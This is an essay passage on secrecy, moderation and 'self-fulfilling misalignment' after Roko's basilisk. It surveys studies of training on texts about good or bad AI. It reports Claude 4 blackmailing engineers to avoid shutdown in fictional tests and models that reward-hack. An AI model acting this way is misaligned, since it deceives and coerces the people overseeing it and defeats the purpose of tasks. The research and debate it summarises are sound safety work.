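Moderators now explain many of their decisions in public. LessWrong's index page *LW Moderation* collects posts about the site's rules, the choice of moderators and individual bans. A February 2018 post about new moderation tools drew 335 comments. In May 2026 a user criticized one ban in a post that takes about fifty minutes to read, and other users added 93 comments.

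Moderators still delete material. They have said that authors always keep access to their own text, and that moderators can usually "unlist" a worrying post instead, so that discussion can continue without the post being easy to find. They also hold newcomers' posts about AI to a higher standard than posts on other subjects, and direct these newcomers to introductory reading. They say they do this because there are so many such posts, not because they fear dangerous ideas.

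The end of the ban is the only one of these changes explicitly connected to the basilisk, because Bensinger announced it in a post on the subject. The others may have been a reaction to the secrecy of 2010, but that is a guess. They could also be explained by the new team that took over the site and rebuilt its software in 2017 and 2018, and by the forum's general habit of public argument, which would naturally extend to its rules.

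### Secrecy at MIRI and other groups

In November 2018 Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, announced that MIRI would keep most of its new research private unless it explicitly decided to release it. Soares worried that a better basic understanding of AI would help other people build more powerful systems before anyone could make them safe. He also wanted researchers to be able to follow an idea without constantly asking whether it would be safe to share.

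Soares's explanation was about what others might do with MIRI's results, not about ideas that harm their readers. The staff had given Karnofsky much the same reason in 2011 for having so little to show. The ban may also have taught them that not publishing something is easier than deleting it later, but this is a guess, and Soares did not say so.

Keeping research secret by default avoids the Streisand effect because nothing is published that might later have to be removed. But it worsens the existing credibility problem, since outsiders cannot judge work they cannot see. In late 2020 MIRI reported that the research it had begun under this policy had largely failed, so the secrecy may not have protected very much.

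Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, published a more detailed policy in 2022. It sorts projects into public, private and secret, with rules about who may know of each. Its stated purpose, like that of MIRI's policy, was to avoid speeding up the development of powerful AI, so it provides no more evidence of a link with the basilisk than MIRI's does.

Another kind of secrecy, about "s-risks" (futures with suffering on an enormous scale), is closer to Roko's subject. *Consider keeping your threat models private*, an early 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that people who study s-risks have kept many of their most worrying scenarios private. The post does not mention the basilisk. Outsiders cannot check this claim, but if it is true, it describes the sort of successful suppression that Houshalter had in mind.

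### What advocates tell scientists

Advocates often leave out the more speculative ideas when they address scientists. Vael Gates, for example, rarely sent interviewees to LessWrong. Soares and Fallenstein illustrated blackmail with a stock-trading AI rather than a future AI that tortures people. An academic reader would find their example easier to take seriously, but they did not say they chose it for that reason.

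The most successful appeal was an even plainer one-sentence statement, published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. It called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and hundreds of other researchers signed it. The organisers explained that people found it difficult to voice such concerns and that a short statement might open up discussion. They did not blame the basilisk for this difficulty, and a short statement is also easier to agree with. Only the wiki's passage on weirdness points connects the basilisk with this kind of restraint, and that passage gives advice without reporting that anyone followed it.

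### Whether writing about hostile AI makes AI hostile

Since 2025, the question of whether writing about AI can be dangerous has returned in a form researchers can test. Developers first train a language model to predict huge amounts of text, much of it from the internet, in a stage called pretraining. They then use post-training to make it behave like a helpful assistant. If the training text is full of AIs that deceive and kill people, the model might learn to expect an AI to act that way, and act that way itself. Researchers call this "self-fulfilling misalignment". Unlike Roko's argument, in which writing about a cruel AI endangered the human reader, this concern is about what the AI learns.

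In January 2025 Hu, Wright and colleagues reported an early test at Anthropic in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. They generated two sets of fake documents about the company's model, Claude. One set described Claude as prone to reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, and the other said that it never did this. Neither set included examples of the behaviour. Training their largest model on the first set raised its rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, and training it on the second set instead lowered the rate to 3.5%. One of the other models showed no increase. Realistic post-training removed nearly all of the worst behaviour and left only weak effects.

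In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) varied what models were trained on from the start. They compared four fairly small models that differed mainly in how much text about AI was in their training data. They gave the models 4,174 questions about what an AI assistant would do, each offering one aligned and one misaligned action. The team had added training documents about similar situations for only some of the questions.

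| What the model read | Misaligned answers, similar situations in the added documents | Misaligned answers, no similar situations added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped far more than removing bad ones. Extra bad examples did little harm, and that harm did not carry over to the other questions. A model that answered at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, so 45% and 51% both indicate almost no preference.

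Training on examples of well-behaved AI still had an effect after post-training. When the models were also told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on these examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. Oddly, the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI behaved better than the one trained without them.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, tested the same idea on a larger reasoning model. Researchers trained versions of the model on 230,000 of Tice's documents, about either good or bad AIs, and then on mathematics, coding and other reasoning problems. They left out safety training so that it would not hide the effect. The version trained on documents about good AIs did better on Tice's questions, but the difference mostly vanished in more realistic conversations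 and tasks. In the conversations, both versions did at least as well as one trained on neither set. OpenAI suggested that either kind of document might make the model more aware of alignment as a subject. If so, removing everything written about misaligned AI could do some harm.

The strongest claim that fiction affected a commercial model came from Anthropic. In tests with fictional scenarios, Claude 4 had sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attributed the blackmail largely to a gap in the model's safety training, which covered conversations but hardly any tasks that involved using tools. They thought the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, most likely from science fiction. Training on documents about Claude's principles and on stories about admirable AIs cut the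 blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

Kutasov and colleagues added good stories without removing the bad ones. Their results show that good stories help, but they are weaker evidence about what caused the blackmail, just as aspirin can cure a headache that wasn't caused by a lack of aspirin. Ars Technica's headline, *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026), nevertheless presented fiction as the main cause.

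Later training can also undo much of what a model learned from reading. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, had a model choose ships for trading runs, either by following a charter of fair rules or by maximising profit. The model first read 190 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text that included descriptions of dispatchers who follow the charter. It then trained on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same choice. When the two later conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers repeated the training with 164 of the examples changed to favour profit, that figure fell to 13%. In conversation, this second model still endorsed the charter about as much as the first. If documents that researchers wrote to shape a model's behaviour have so little lasting effect, stray forum posts probably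 have less, but good stories are also unreliable protection for the same reason.

A filter that looks only for stories about AI may also miss text that influences a model's behavior. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that when researchers trained a model on 6,000 stories about human characters, the assistant took on the traits of the characters who resembled it.

Roko's post itself is very unlikely to have made any model worse. A 2,000-word post is about 2,700 tokens. Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens about misaligned AI to training data, the equivalent of two million such posts, and misaligned answers rose by six percentage points on one set of questions and not at all on the other. Everything written about the basilisk since 2010 adds up to far less text than that.

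### Filters, labels and silence

Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, brought the problem of self-fulfilling misalignment to wide attention in March 2025 with *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, agreed with the post but asked for a prominent statement that people should still discuss how AI might go wrong. He expected others to use Turner's idea to mock "silly doomers". Turner at first called such a statement defensive writing, then added a note headed "Intervene on AI training, not on human conversations". He doubted that self-censorship could make a difference among trillions of training tokens. He also told Transformer, for its article *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, that self-fulfilling misalignment was still "pretty hypothetical".

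Kokotajlo's group had its own reason to care, since it writes detailed scenarios about AI takeover, and Tice's team used one of them to generate test questions. The group's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argued that post-training shapes a model's values more than pretraining does, and that developers should clean their data if this turned out to be wrong. It compared asking everyone to keep quiet to getting into a self-driving car that takes its destination from all human writing, and then begging people never to mention Death Valley. A commenter on Turner's post added that silence would come too late because *2001: A Space Odyssey* already exists.

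*Consider keeping your threat models private* comes closest to recommending silence, though it leaves the decision to the writer. Its author thought most discussion could stay public, but advised people to keep a scenario private if it was new, very hard to think of, or especially horrific. Roko's post would have qualified in 2010. The author wanted people to share such scenarios privately with those who could act on them, which is close to what Bensinger thought Roko should have done.

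Most other proposals do not restrict human readers. *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset* suggests that developers could exclude LessWrong and similar sites entirely, which it calls "the sledgehammer approach". *Should we exclude alignment research from AI training* asks whether people might want to discuss AIs "out of their earshot", and notes that the main forums were not asking AI companies' crawlers to stay away at the time. LessWrong users have also proposed a checkbox for authors to ask developers not to train on a post.

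Unlike the ban, these measures still let people read and criticise the text. Researchers can also train models with and without it to see whether removing it helps, whereas in 2010 nobody could test whether deleting Roko's post had made anyone safer.

Filters and labels have their own problems. Some crawlers ignore requests to stay away, and a model can retrieve a page during a web search even if its developers never trained it on that page. An AI that helps with safety research also needs information about how AIs go wrong. Authors who trust a label too much might publish things they would otherwise have kept private. Labels can also attract human readers. Some researchers ask developers to leave sensitive documents out of training by adding a unique code called a "canary string", and one LessWrong user has noticed that searching for the code is a good way to find interesting things to read.
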